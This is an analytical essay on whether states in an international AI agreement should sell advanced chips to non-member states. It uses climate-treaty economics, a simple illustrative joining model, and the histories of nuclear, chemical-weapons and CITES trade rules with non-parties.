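US rules give a Malaysian data center operator little reason to accept safeguards. Members of an AI agreement could make the same mistake with governments if they sold chips to outside states, leaving those states little reason to join.

Members of the agreement have to limit what their companies train and let foreign inspectors watch them. The argument against selling is that a state that can buy the chips without accepting these duties probably will, and members that notice may leave to get the same deal. The argument for selling is that some states will not join whatever the members do. If members refuse to supply these states, members have no say over how they use chips from elsewhere, whereas a conditional sale brings at least some limits and inspections. Both arguments can be right, because the first is about states that would otherwise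 join or stay.

A few outsiders could undo the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to follow the two powers, partly in return for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If outsiders can have that access too, they have one less reason to join.

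### Barrett on trade bans

Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties, where a state that refuses to cut its pollution still benefits from other states' cuts. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) finds that the threat of a sudden climate shift makes this free-riding worse and shrinks the group of countries that cooperate. A greater danger therefore doesn't necessarily bring more states into a treaty.

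*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes pollution as a prisoners' dilemma between states. Each state does better by polluting, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all stopped. No court can force them to stop, so a treaty works only if states find it in their own interest to join and comply.

A ban on trade with non-members can change that choice. An outsider loses five trading partners if five states out of a hundred have joined, but almost its whole market if 95 have. Each state therefore wants to join as long as enough others do, which economists call a coordination game. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which lets governments coordinate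 their decisions. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this effect in the ozone treaty, where outsiders' market for refrigerants shrank with each new member until the rest had little choice but to join.

With chips, which states join matters more than how many. If every important state in the supply chain joined, including China, a ban on sales to outsiders could cut them off almost from the first day. If China stayed out and sold to anyone, a hundred small members would not make up for its absence.

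Selling chips to outsiders on easy terms removes the loss that made them want to join, which brings back the original dilemma. It could also make members more likely to break the rules. Barrett argues that the worst violation a treaty must deter is a member behaving as if it had never joined, so a treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter them from cheating. But if outsiders can buy chips on easy terms, a member that cheats has little to fear from expulsion.

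Barrett, however, considers sanctions acceptable only against free-riders. He thinks they could be unfair to a country that damages the environment but has no interest in protecting it. An outside state that follows all of an AI agreement's limits is not free-riding either, so his principle supports an exception for it.

A ban must also be credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that harsher punishments are usually less credible, partly because, as his earlier article explains, they often hurt the countries that impose them. The ozone ban was credible because without it, production would have moved to non-members. In Barrett's account, the threat worked without members having to carry it out. A chip ban would cost members sales, but it would also stop forbidden AI development from moving abroad. Exempting buyers that keep the limits would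 reduce the lost sales, which might make the ban easier to maintain.

Other economists are less confident about sanctions. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modeled two groups of countries that differed in their fuel needs and exposure to environmental damage. Depending on how much the groups differed, the threat of an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* also finds that sanctions can impede cooperation, because they make it cheaper for a country to act alone.

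### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates how large a penalty it would take to make countries join. He starts with a country that sets climate policy purely in its own interest:

welfare = output − cost of cutting emissions − climate damage

The country pays for all of its own emissions cuts, but most of the benefit goes to others. In the simplest version of the model, the country sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25 and the country produces a tenth of world output, it charges its polluters $2.50 a ton. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one.

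Voluntary treaties barely improve on this. As more countries cooperate, the best carbon price for the group rises, and so does the amount each country can save by leaving. If all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

Nordhaus therefore proposes a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariffs from 0 to 10%. For each version, a program switched randomly chosen regions in or out of the club. It kept a change if the switched regions were better off, and stopped when it found no further improvement.

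His example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25 and a club that all other high-income countries have joined:

| Tariff on non-members | US gain per year if it joins | US gain per year if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, no region joined any version of the club. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target did. Most countries found it cheaper to pay the tariff than to cut emissions that much, and a tariff does less harm when few countries impose it. An AI agreement with very strict limits on training could similarly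 achieve less than a milder one.

The comparison with chips is imperfect because a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, while refusing to sell chips costs the seller money. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Most importantly, countries in his model can only join or stay out, which he calls central to the design. A clause that lets complying non-parties buy chips adds a third choice, so his results can't show how many states would join an agreement with such a clause.

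Naghavi (2010), in *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization*, models something closer to a conditional offer, in which countries get free trade if they meet environmental standards. Countries comply if the standards are not too strict compared with the damage from pollution. This supports offering access as a reward, but only on terms that are not too strict for buyers.

### A simple model of the choice

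A few lines of algebra show how the terms for outsiders affect the decision to join. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses six quantities:

- *V* is the value of the chips to the state.
- *s* is the cost of the security terms.
- *u* is the cost of the agreement's limits on use.
- *f* is the value of benefits that only members get.
- *d* is the fraction of *V* that outsiders lose through delays and caps.
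- *k* is the share of the use limits that outsiders must meet, from 0 to 1.

The state compares two payoffs:

joining = V − s − u + f

staying out with access = (1 − d)V − s − ku

Joining is at least as good when V − s − u + f ≥ (1 − d)V − s − ku. Subtracting V − s from both sides leaves −u + f ≥ −dV − ku, which rearranges to:

dV + f ≥ (1 − k)u

The left side is what the state gives up by staying out, and the right side is what it saves. The cost of security cancels because the state pays it either way. The model also omits the safety the state gains from other states' restraint, on the assumption that it gets this whether or not it joins.

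Suppose V = 100, s = 10, u = 30, f = 5 and d = 0.1. Joining is then worth 100 − 10 − 30 + 5 = 65 to the state. If it stays out, it loses 10 in chip value and 5 in benefits but gains (1 − *k*) × 30 from lighter use limits. It joins only if that gain is no more than 15, so *k* must be at least 0.5. If outsiders had to meet only a quarter of the use limits (*k* = 0.25), staying out would be worth 90 − 10 − 7.5 = 72.5, which is more than 65, so the state would not join.

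Now suppose the use limits reduce the state's payoff by 120, perhaps because it has an ambitious AI company. Joining yields −25, so the state never joins, since it gets 0 by doing without the chips. But if *k* is 0.25, access yields 90 − 10 − 30 = 50, and the state accepts a quarter of the limits. It would accept up to two-thirds of them before access became worse than doing without the chips.

A deal that benefits this state does not necessarily benefit the members. Under an effective ban, the state would have no advanced chips and could train very little. With access, it would have the chips and face only some of the limits. Members gain from the deal mainly if the state would otherwise have obtained chips elsewhere, so the argument for selling depends heavily on whether other suppliers would provide them.

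The ozone treaty's exception resembles *k* = 1, because an outside state had to meet the same control measures as a member. At *k* = 1 the right side of the condition is zero, so staying out saves nothing. Provisions like this, which restrict trade with non-parties unless they conform to the treaty, are one of the two most common kinds, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023). Terms limited to security resemble *k* = 0. The published US terms for G42 and Humain come close to that, since none of them caps training. In the example, a state at *k* = 0 would join only if the use limits cost it 15 or less.

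The costs of an agreement would differ from state to state, but a published offer would give them all the same terms. If everything except *u* stays as in the example, states join under a total ban whenever *u* is 95 or less. An offer changes this as follows:

| Terms for outsiders | *u* of states that still join | *u* of states that now stay out instead of joining | *u* of states that only the offer attracts |
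|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Up to 95 | None | None |
| k = 0, d = 0.1 | Up to 15 | 15–95 | Any above 95 |
| k = 0.25, d = 0.1 | Up to 20 | 20–95 | 95–320 |
| k = 0.75, d = 0.1 | Up to 60 | 60–95 | 95–107 |
| k = 0.25, d = 0.4 | Up to 60 | 60–95 | 95–200 |
| k = 1, d = 0.1 | Up to 95 | None | None |

In this model, any offer good enough to attract new states also draws away some that would have joined. A state with *u* = 95 gains nothing from joining, so it will prefer any offer that appeals to a state with even higher costs. The loss might be small in practice if few states fall in the affected range.

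Members could avoid the loss by negotiating separate terms with each state, as the United States did with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But every state would then exaggerate how much the limits would hurt it. Members could also weaken the agreement for everyone, as happened under the Kyoto Protocol to keep some countries in. After the United States abandoned the treaty, the remaining countries eased the emission limits for Canada, Japan and Russia to make ratification more attractive, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). A separate offer to outsiders at least leaves the members' limits intact.

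The model also assumes that states stay out because of the limits. Some stay out because their parliaments are slow or, in Taiwan's case, because others won't admit them. If domestic politics made the act of joining worth 20 less to the first state (*u* = 30), joining would be worth 45 and access at *k* = 1 would be worth 50, so the state would stay out but observe every limit. Full equivalence attracts no state in the table, but it works well for states like this one.

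### Chips from another supplier

A state that can buy chips elsewhere, with no limits on their use, has another alternative to joining. Let *w* be the value of those chips to the state after all costs. They may be slower or harder to program, so *w* will usually be less than *V*.

A ban keeps the first state in the agreement only while *w* is below the 65 that it gets from joining. For the second state (*u* = 120), members' terms must leave it at least as well off as the other supplier would:

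highest acceptable k = ((1 − d)V − s − w) ÷ u

| Value of substitute chips (*w*) | Does a ban make the first state join? | Highest *k* the second state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 40 | Yes | 0.33 |
| 60 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 70 | No | 0.08 |
| 80 | No | 0 |

Good substitutes therefore weaken both the ban and the offer. As *w* rises, members have to drop more of the use limits to make a sale, and when it reaches 80, the buyer will accept only the security terms. A state might also buy from both suppliers, using members' chips for permitted work and the other supplier's chips for forbidden training. To prevent this, members would have to apply the use limits to all of the state's chips, as the ozone exception applied to all of a state's consumption.

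The chip supply chain gives members a strong position for now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares it with the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control because they can also be used to make weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one company. According to the proposal, states would take part in chip controls to keep their access, even if they opposed the controls at first.

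Banning chip sales to outsiders helps new suppliers by giving them customers who can't buy from members. Conditional sales would keep some of those customers and might slow the growth of a rival industry. This is the best argument for an offer with fairly light terms, and it is strongest if China stays outside the agreement. If China joins, few outsiders could get good substitutes for some years, so members could insist on much stricter terms.

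### Ways to preserve the reason to join

Full equivalence is the most reliable remedy because it works even if the use limits are very burdensome. Members would have to inspect outsiders as closely as they inspect each other, since a limit that nobody checks places little burden on a state. Nuclear suppliers accepted less than full equivalence when they exempted India. At the other extreme, *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* advises negotiators of a plastics treaty to consider a complete ban on imports of plastics from non-parties. A similar ban on chips would be simpler to enforce than equivalence, but it would shut out Taiwan's factories unless Taiwan could join.

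Quantity caps preserve the reason to join by raising *d*. In two rows of the table above, the same states remain members, those with *u* up to 60. Outsiders meet three-quarters of the use limits in one row, and in the other they meet a quarter and lose 40% of the chips' value to a cap. The cap attracts far more new states because, in the model, it takes the same value from every buyer, while use limits take the most from the states that won't join. Real buyers vary more than buyers in the model. A cap hardly affects a state that wants a few thousand chips, but even that many could exceed a strict training limit within days, so members would still need some limit on training.

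Benefits reserved for members raise *f*, making it more attractive to join without making outsiders worse off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a joint research laboratory and for sharing AI's benefits among signatories. According to Barrett, richer members of the ozone treaty had paid $2.27 billion into its fund for developing countries by July 2007. If the terms for outsiders covered only security, members would need to raise *f* from 5 to 20 to keep the example's first state as a member.

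Somebody has to pay for these benefits, however. Barrett argues that the ozone fund replaced part of the problem of getting rich countries to cut their emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for poorer countries' cuts. Payments also invite endless bargaining. In an example from Nordhaus, three regions agree to share a surplus of 300 equally, but a majority can change the deal. Two regions can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can overturn that division or any other.

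Money may not be enough to persuade a state that leads in AI to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to enter an AI treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. A state may refuse if it is likely to win the race, values victory highly and sees little risk of catastrophe. A state with an 80% chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions about the other two factors. If the leading state refuses, the state that is behind can offer concessions. Chip access would do little to persuade a leader that already has plenty of chips.

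A state given access for a limited time may still join when it ends. Suppose members sell to the first state on security terms alone for two years, then stop. The state gets 80 a year while outside and then joins for 65, so members lose two years of its restraint but gain a member. The ozone Parties kept their exemptions short, and the applicants that had never joined but whose data passed review all joined within about two years. But chips, unlike CFCs, aren't used up. If the state's old chips are still worth 70 a year to it in the third year, it has no reason yet to join for 65. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers the best chips hard to stockpile, and a state that wants to stay at the frontier needs new ones. But a state that only wants to exceed a fixed training limit can do so with old chips. Members could reduce this problem by leasing chips or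 by requiring the use limits to continue after sales end.

Members could also replace the offer with a ban on sales to outsiders once enough states had joined. This follows from Barrett's coordination game, in which a trade ban has little effect until most trading partners belong to the agreement. Until then, the offer would place some controls on sales. For chips, the switch should depend on members' share of world production rather than their number, because the ban would work only if outsiders had few other places to buy.

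Outsiders would benefit from delaying such a trigger. A chip-making state with easy access could stay out to keep members' share of production below the threshold. Members could also set a final date, so that the offer would end then even if the threshold had not been reached. They would also have to resist their own chip companies, which would want to keep the customers. Ending the offer automatically unless members voted to renew it would make this easier. Members could keep a separate full-equivalence clause open indefinitely for Taiwan and other outsiders that accept every limit but cannot join.

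## What happened when outsiders could buy nuclear and chemical goods

Existing treaties provide some evidence of how governments behave when they can buy without joining, which models can't show. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and CITES (the treaty on trade in endangered species) have traded with non-members under conditions, most of which they later tightened. The main exception is India, which in 2008 gained access to nuclear trade without joining the NPT or giving up its nuclear weapons.

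### Nuclear sales before 1992

States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They also accept nuclear safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that material isn't going into weapons. The treaty text quoted in the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995) applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all of these states' peaceful activities.

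Buyers outside the treaty had a lighter burden. Article III.2, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. It does not clearly require the buyer to open its other sites. In 1974 a group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee settled on three minimum conditions, according to Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*:

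- The buyer promised not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion.
- The IAEA inspected the goods and any nuclear material made with them.
- The buyer could resell them only to a state that accepted the same conditions.

An outside state could therefore buy one reactor, build a copy and keep inspectors out of the copy, while a member with the same two reactors had to open both to inspectors.

India's test of a nuclear explosive in 1974 showed the danger of exporting nuclear goods without safeguards. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, without any safeguards (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*, drawing on government archives). The United States responded by bringing the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to sell only to states that accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of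 a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. France refused. It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and considered tying exports to the treaty discriminatory. In 1975 Britain explored a compromise in which any plant that handled inspected material would also be inspected, but American officials doubted that it would work.

The suppliers left full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines they published in 1978, and the group did not meet again for more than 13 years. Strulak, who chaired its 1992 meeting, blames the commercial interests of some suppliers. Stewart puts more weight on France's refusal and on a deliberate decision to pause the meetings. Both explanations are plausible, since a supplier with easier terms could win the customers that others turned away.

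Some suppliers adopted the stricter rule on their own: Canada in 1976, the United States in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. In 1979 Argentina, then outside the NPT, ordered a reactor from West Germany, which demanded less inspection than Canada did.

### Why suppliers required full-scope safeguards

The suppliers changed course after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Many NSG members had sold Iraq equipment and technology that it used in the program. By then the Cold War was over, and several of the holdouts had changed their policies.

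On April 3, 1992, in Warsaw, the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should not authorize nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA could apply safeguards to all the state's current and future peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) exempts contracts already signed and allows an exception for goods essential to the safety of existing plants. Each supplier could add further conditions.

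A buyer could meet the new condition without joining the NPT if it accepted the same inspections as a member, which made the condition similar to the ozone treaty's exception. Argentina and Brazil agreed to full inspections in 1991, while both were outside the treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They are the best nuclear example of states that complied before joining, but both had also returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry.

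The suppliers don't seem to have changed the rule mainly to encourage states to join. Iraq, whose program prompted the change, was already a member. The lighter terms for outsiders had not kept most states out of the treaty either. Müller, in *Prospects for the fourth review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, counts 130 parties in 1985 and 141 at the start of 1990. By 2008 there were 189, but many of the new members were newly independent states, such as the former Soviet republics.

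The treaty had 141 members in 1990, but it still lacked several of the states whose membership mattered most. India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had not joined, and all six had substantial nuclear programs.

### How India separated its civil and military sites

India had refused for decades to join the NPT. It could not join and keep its weapons, because the treaty recognizes only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. In July 2005 the United States offered to seek an exception for India from American law and the NSG's rules. In return, India would separate its civil and military nuclear sites and open the civil ones to inspection.

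India's Ministry of External Affairs said in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) that India would offer 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors for inspection by 2014, raising the inspected share of its thermal capacity from 19% to 65%. The United States would support India's efforts to build a fuel reserve large enough to protect the reactors from supply cuts throughout their lifetimes.

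The figure of 14 overstates the change. Four of the reactors were already under inspection, and Russia was supplying two more that were under construction. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, therefore counted eight additional reactors, all Indian heavy-water reactors of 220 megawatts each.

India kept the other eight thermal reactors outside inspection, along with both of its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. It called three heavy-water plants civilian but did not offer them for inspection. It promised to shut down the CIRUS reactor in 2010. India also excluded sites that ordinarily did civilian work if they were located within a larger military complex, and it alone would decide which future reactors were civilian.

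### The inspection agreement and the NSG's decision

India and the IAEA then negotiated an inspection agreement, which the agency's board approved on August 1, 2008. The *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) places a site under inspection when India, "on the basis of its sole determination", notifies the agency. India may not use any inspected item for a military purpose. This ban also covers nuclear material produced in an inspected reactor or from supplied material, including later generations of it. But the agency may not interfere with anything India developed independently for its own purposes.

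One provision lets India take unspecified "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. Critics could fear that these measures include removing reactors from inspection. India had promised in its separation plan to keep its civil sites under inspection permanently, but only on the understanding that it would have reliable fuel.

The NSG still had to waive the full-scope condition, which required a consensus of its 45 governments. A meeting in August 2008 failed to reach one, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). The group approved the exemption on September 6. WILPF, an international women's peace organization, says six governments had openly opposed it and accuses the United States of strong-arming them. Formally, each of the six could have blocked the exemption, but none did so against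 the United States, the group's most powerful member.

The exemption let NSG members sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use at inspected civil sites. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) bases this on seven commitments and actions by India:

- separating its civil sites and declaring them to the IAEA;
- concluding the inspection agreement;
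- promising to sign an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access to information;
- not passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it;
- running an effective national export control system;
- matching the NSG's control lists and following its guidelines;
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and supporting talks on a treaty to stop producing material for weapons.

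According to its separation plan, India had already met most of the last four commitments by 2006, so the main new concessions were the separation and the inspections.

The exemption had no expiry date or limit on quantities. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the exemption also didn't say what would happen if India tested a nuclear weapon again. Members agreed to consult if a problem arose and to act under a paragraph of their guidelines that covers a buyer's violations, including a nuclear explosion. But they would have to agree on a response after the violation, when some would have reactors and fuel contracts in India to protect.

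### What India did afterward

India kept its promise on the 14 reactors. The table compares the schedule that Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan update*, published with the dates in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020):

| Reactors | Planned year | Year India notified the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 2006 | 2009 |
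| Rajasthan 5 | 2007 | 2009 |
| Rajasthan 6 | 2008 | 2009 |
| Rajasthan 3–4 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1–2 | 2012 | 2010 |
| Narora 1–2 | 2014 | 2014 |

India delayed at first because of the negotiations, as it would not open more sites until it had an agreement. Other promises took longer to keep. India was to open a spent-fuel store at Tarapur by 2009 but did not list it until December 2012. The IAEA did not publish India's Additional Protocol until July 2014.

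India has also listed more reactors for inspection than the original 14. By August 2020 it had added six, bringing the total number of inspected facilities to 29, and the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* records a further addition in January 2023. Four of those six reactors were Indian-built. India had promised to list its future civil reactors, but it could have classified these as military. It probably listed them partly because only inspected reactors can use imported fuel.

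This is evidence that conditional access can bring more sites under inspection even when the buyer chooses which to offer. It also makes sales easier to manage. For example, BIS tells American exporters to check the IAEA's current list of inspected sites.

India bought uranium from several countries after 2008, including France, Russia and Kazakhstan. It has not joined the NPT. It applied to join the NSG in 2016, but China has insisted that new members belong to the NPT.

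Pakistan, also a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, did not get an exemption. But China kept selling it reactors, arguing that the sales were covered by an agreement made before China joined the NSG in 2004. The IAEA inspects those reactors but not Pakistan's military sites, so Pakistan has been buying on much the same terms as outsiders did before 1992. The 1992 decision made such arguments possible by exempting existing agreements. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this by setting a date on which old chip contracts end.

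### Arguments over the exemption

Critics objected that India had obtained the trade benefits of membership and kept its weapons. Other states had given up the option of building weapons in return for similar benefits. WILPF said the exemption violated the NPT and undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear technology. The claim of a violation is disputable, because until 1992 suppliers had treated inspection of the supplied goods as enough under Article III.2. But NPT members had endorsed the full-scope condition at their 1995 conference, so they had reason to feel that the suppliers had gone back on it.

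The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that, under the American and international standard of the time, only comprehensive safeguards could give enough assurance that trade would not help India make weapons. It also reported experts' advice to look at the types of facilities covered as well as their number, since some pose a greater danger than others. A plan can cover 65% of a country's capacity and still leave out the plants best suited to making weapons material.

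Imported fuel can also help a weapons program without being used in it. Before the deal, India would have had to fuel the eight additional reactors, with a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, from its own limited uranium. Importing fuel for them let India use that uranium elsewhere, including in reactors that nobody inspects. A state that bought chips from two suppliers could divide its work in the same way.

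Prime Minister Manmohan Singh presented the decision as overdue recognition of India's conduct. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), he cited India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and welcomed the end of its isolation. India's government had also openly stated in its plan that the purpose was never to constrain the weapons program.

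Defenders can also argue that refusing to sell had achieved little. During 34 years of restrictions on nuclear trade, India built weapons and tested them again. The exemption at least let inspectors into sites they couldn't visit before. This argument is strong if India would never have joined, which seems likely, since joining would have meant disarming. It doesn't address the concern about domestic uranium, and it has little bearing on states that are less determined to stay out.

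No member is known to have left the treaty because of the deal, though the deal could have harmed the treaty by making members regret joining. Most members had no weapons program and no prospect of getting the same offer. The exemption named only India and set no criteria that other states could meet. This limited the damage to membership, but it also meant that neither Pakistan nor Israel could earn access by doing what India had done.

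### The chemical trade ban of 2000

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on April 29, 1997. It sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Members may sell the chemicals to outsiders on different terms for each list, as Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain:

| List | Examples | Sales to non-parties |
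|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since April 29, 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Outside states could still buy Schedule 2 chemicals with an end-use certificate during the three years before the ban. They knew exactly when sales would stop and had time to join or find substitutes. The ban exempts certain products with low concentrations of the chemicals and consumer goods packaged for personal use.

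For Schedule 3 chemicals, the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and not resold. It must also state their types and quantities, their intended uses, and the names and addresses of the users. This burden is light, since an outside buyer mainly has to provide a document, while members have to declare their chemical industry's activities and accept inspections.

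Rautenbach and Kumar say the trade measures effectively promoted membership. They work for the organization that implements the convention and do not separate the effect of the measures from other causes. The dates when states joined fit their claim only loosely. Twelve states joined in 2000, six of them in the eleven weeks before the ban began, including Malaysia, Colombia and Kazakhstan. Only four joined in 2001. This looks like a rush to meet the deadline, but six is a small number, and some of those states may have been about to ratify anyway.

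More states joined later without a new trade deadline. Between 2003 and 2005, 27 states joined as the organization stepped up its efforts to recruit the remaining ones. Libya joined in 2004 as it gave up its weapons programs, and Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American military strikes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, even though outsiders could always buy Schedule 3 chemicals on easy terms. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside despite the ban on selling them Schedule 2 chemicals. Israel has a large chemical industry, so the ban must cost it something, but its security reasons for staying out evidently matter more to it.

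### Wildlife permits from non-members

CITES (1973) regulates trade in endangered species through permits. Under Article X, a member may accept "comparable documentation" from an outside state if the paperwork "substantially conforms" to the treaty's requirements. Each member decides this for itself, whereas the ozone treaty required a finding from all the members. A trader whose papers one country rejects can therefore try another.

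Members tightened their practice in 1981, 1992 and 1994 because smugglers were using outside states. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)* notes that illegal trade appeared to avoid members and to seek routes through non-members, especially for Appendix I species, the most endangered. It recommends that members accept an outside state's permit only if it:

- carries the name, stamp and signature of a competent authority;
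- identifies the species and certifies where the specimen came from;
- for an export of a species in Appendix I or II, certifies that a scientific body found no harm to the species' survival and that nobody obtained the specimen illegally.

The outside state must also have updated the details of its authorities within the past two years, unless the secretariat has newer information. Members should trade wild Appendix I specimens with outsiders only in special cases that benefit conservation or the specimens' welfare, and only after consulting the secretariat. The recommendations also cover goods passing through outside states.

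After these changes, CITES relied less on a general test of whether paperwork was similar and more on specific checks and central advice. An AI agreement that let each supplier judge whether a buyer's documents were "comparable" would probably need the same changes. But the stricter system still relies on documents, and a forged or carelessly issued permit can pass.

### Separating trade from other reasons for joining

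None of these cases isolates the effect of selling to outsiders. Measuring it would require similar states that faced different terms, or a change in terms while everything else stayed the same. The nuclear rule changed just as the Cold War ended and new states appeared. The chemical ban began on a date announced years earlier, so a state could have joined in 1998 because of a ban that started in 2000. CITES tightened its rules in several steps while its membership was growing.

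States also joined for reasons that had little to do with buying goods. Some wanted their neighbors to give up weapons, some were under pressure from allies, and a few had just become independent and joined many treaties at once. Counting members before and after a rule change mixes these motives. It also counts a small island state the same as a country with a weapons program.

These cases are better evidence of how conditions work than of how many states join because of them. Before 1992, suppliers with strict rules lost sales to those with easier ones. India listed more reactors for inspection when doing so gave it access to fuel. CITES members found that traders used non-member states to get around permit requirements. These observations come from what buyers and sellers did, so they don't depend on knowing why a state joined.

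### Goods that run out and chips that keep working

A supplier of fuel or chemicals has more power over its customers than a supplier of chips, because chips keep working after sales stop. India's heavy-water reactors need new fuel almost continuously, and a textile factory uses up each delivery of thiodiglycol. Ending deliveries hurts these buyers once their stocks run low.

India asked for support in building a lifetime fuel reserve because it knew how much power its suppliers would have. A buyer with a large enough reserve no longer depends on the next delivery, which is the position chip buyers are in from the start.

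The reactor itself is a closer comparison, since it also runs for decades. Nuclear suppliers required inspections to continue after the sale. Under India's agreement, material stays under safeguards until it is used up, can no longer serve a nuclear purpose, leaves the country or meets another agreed condition. India can also remove material from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount of the same element. A chip agreement could similarly require inspections of a chip to continue until the buyer destroys it, returns it or submits one of equal computing power for inspection instead.

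The agreement's rules also cover nuclear material made with supplied goods, so inspectors track the plutonium that a supplied reactor produces. Members of an AI agreement could similarly place limits on any model trained on supplied chips and on later versions of that model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so limits on models would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips.
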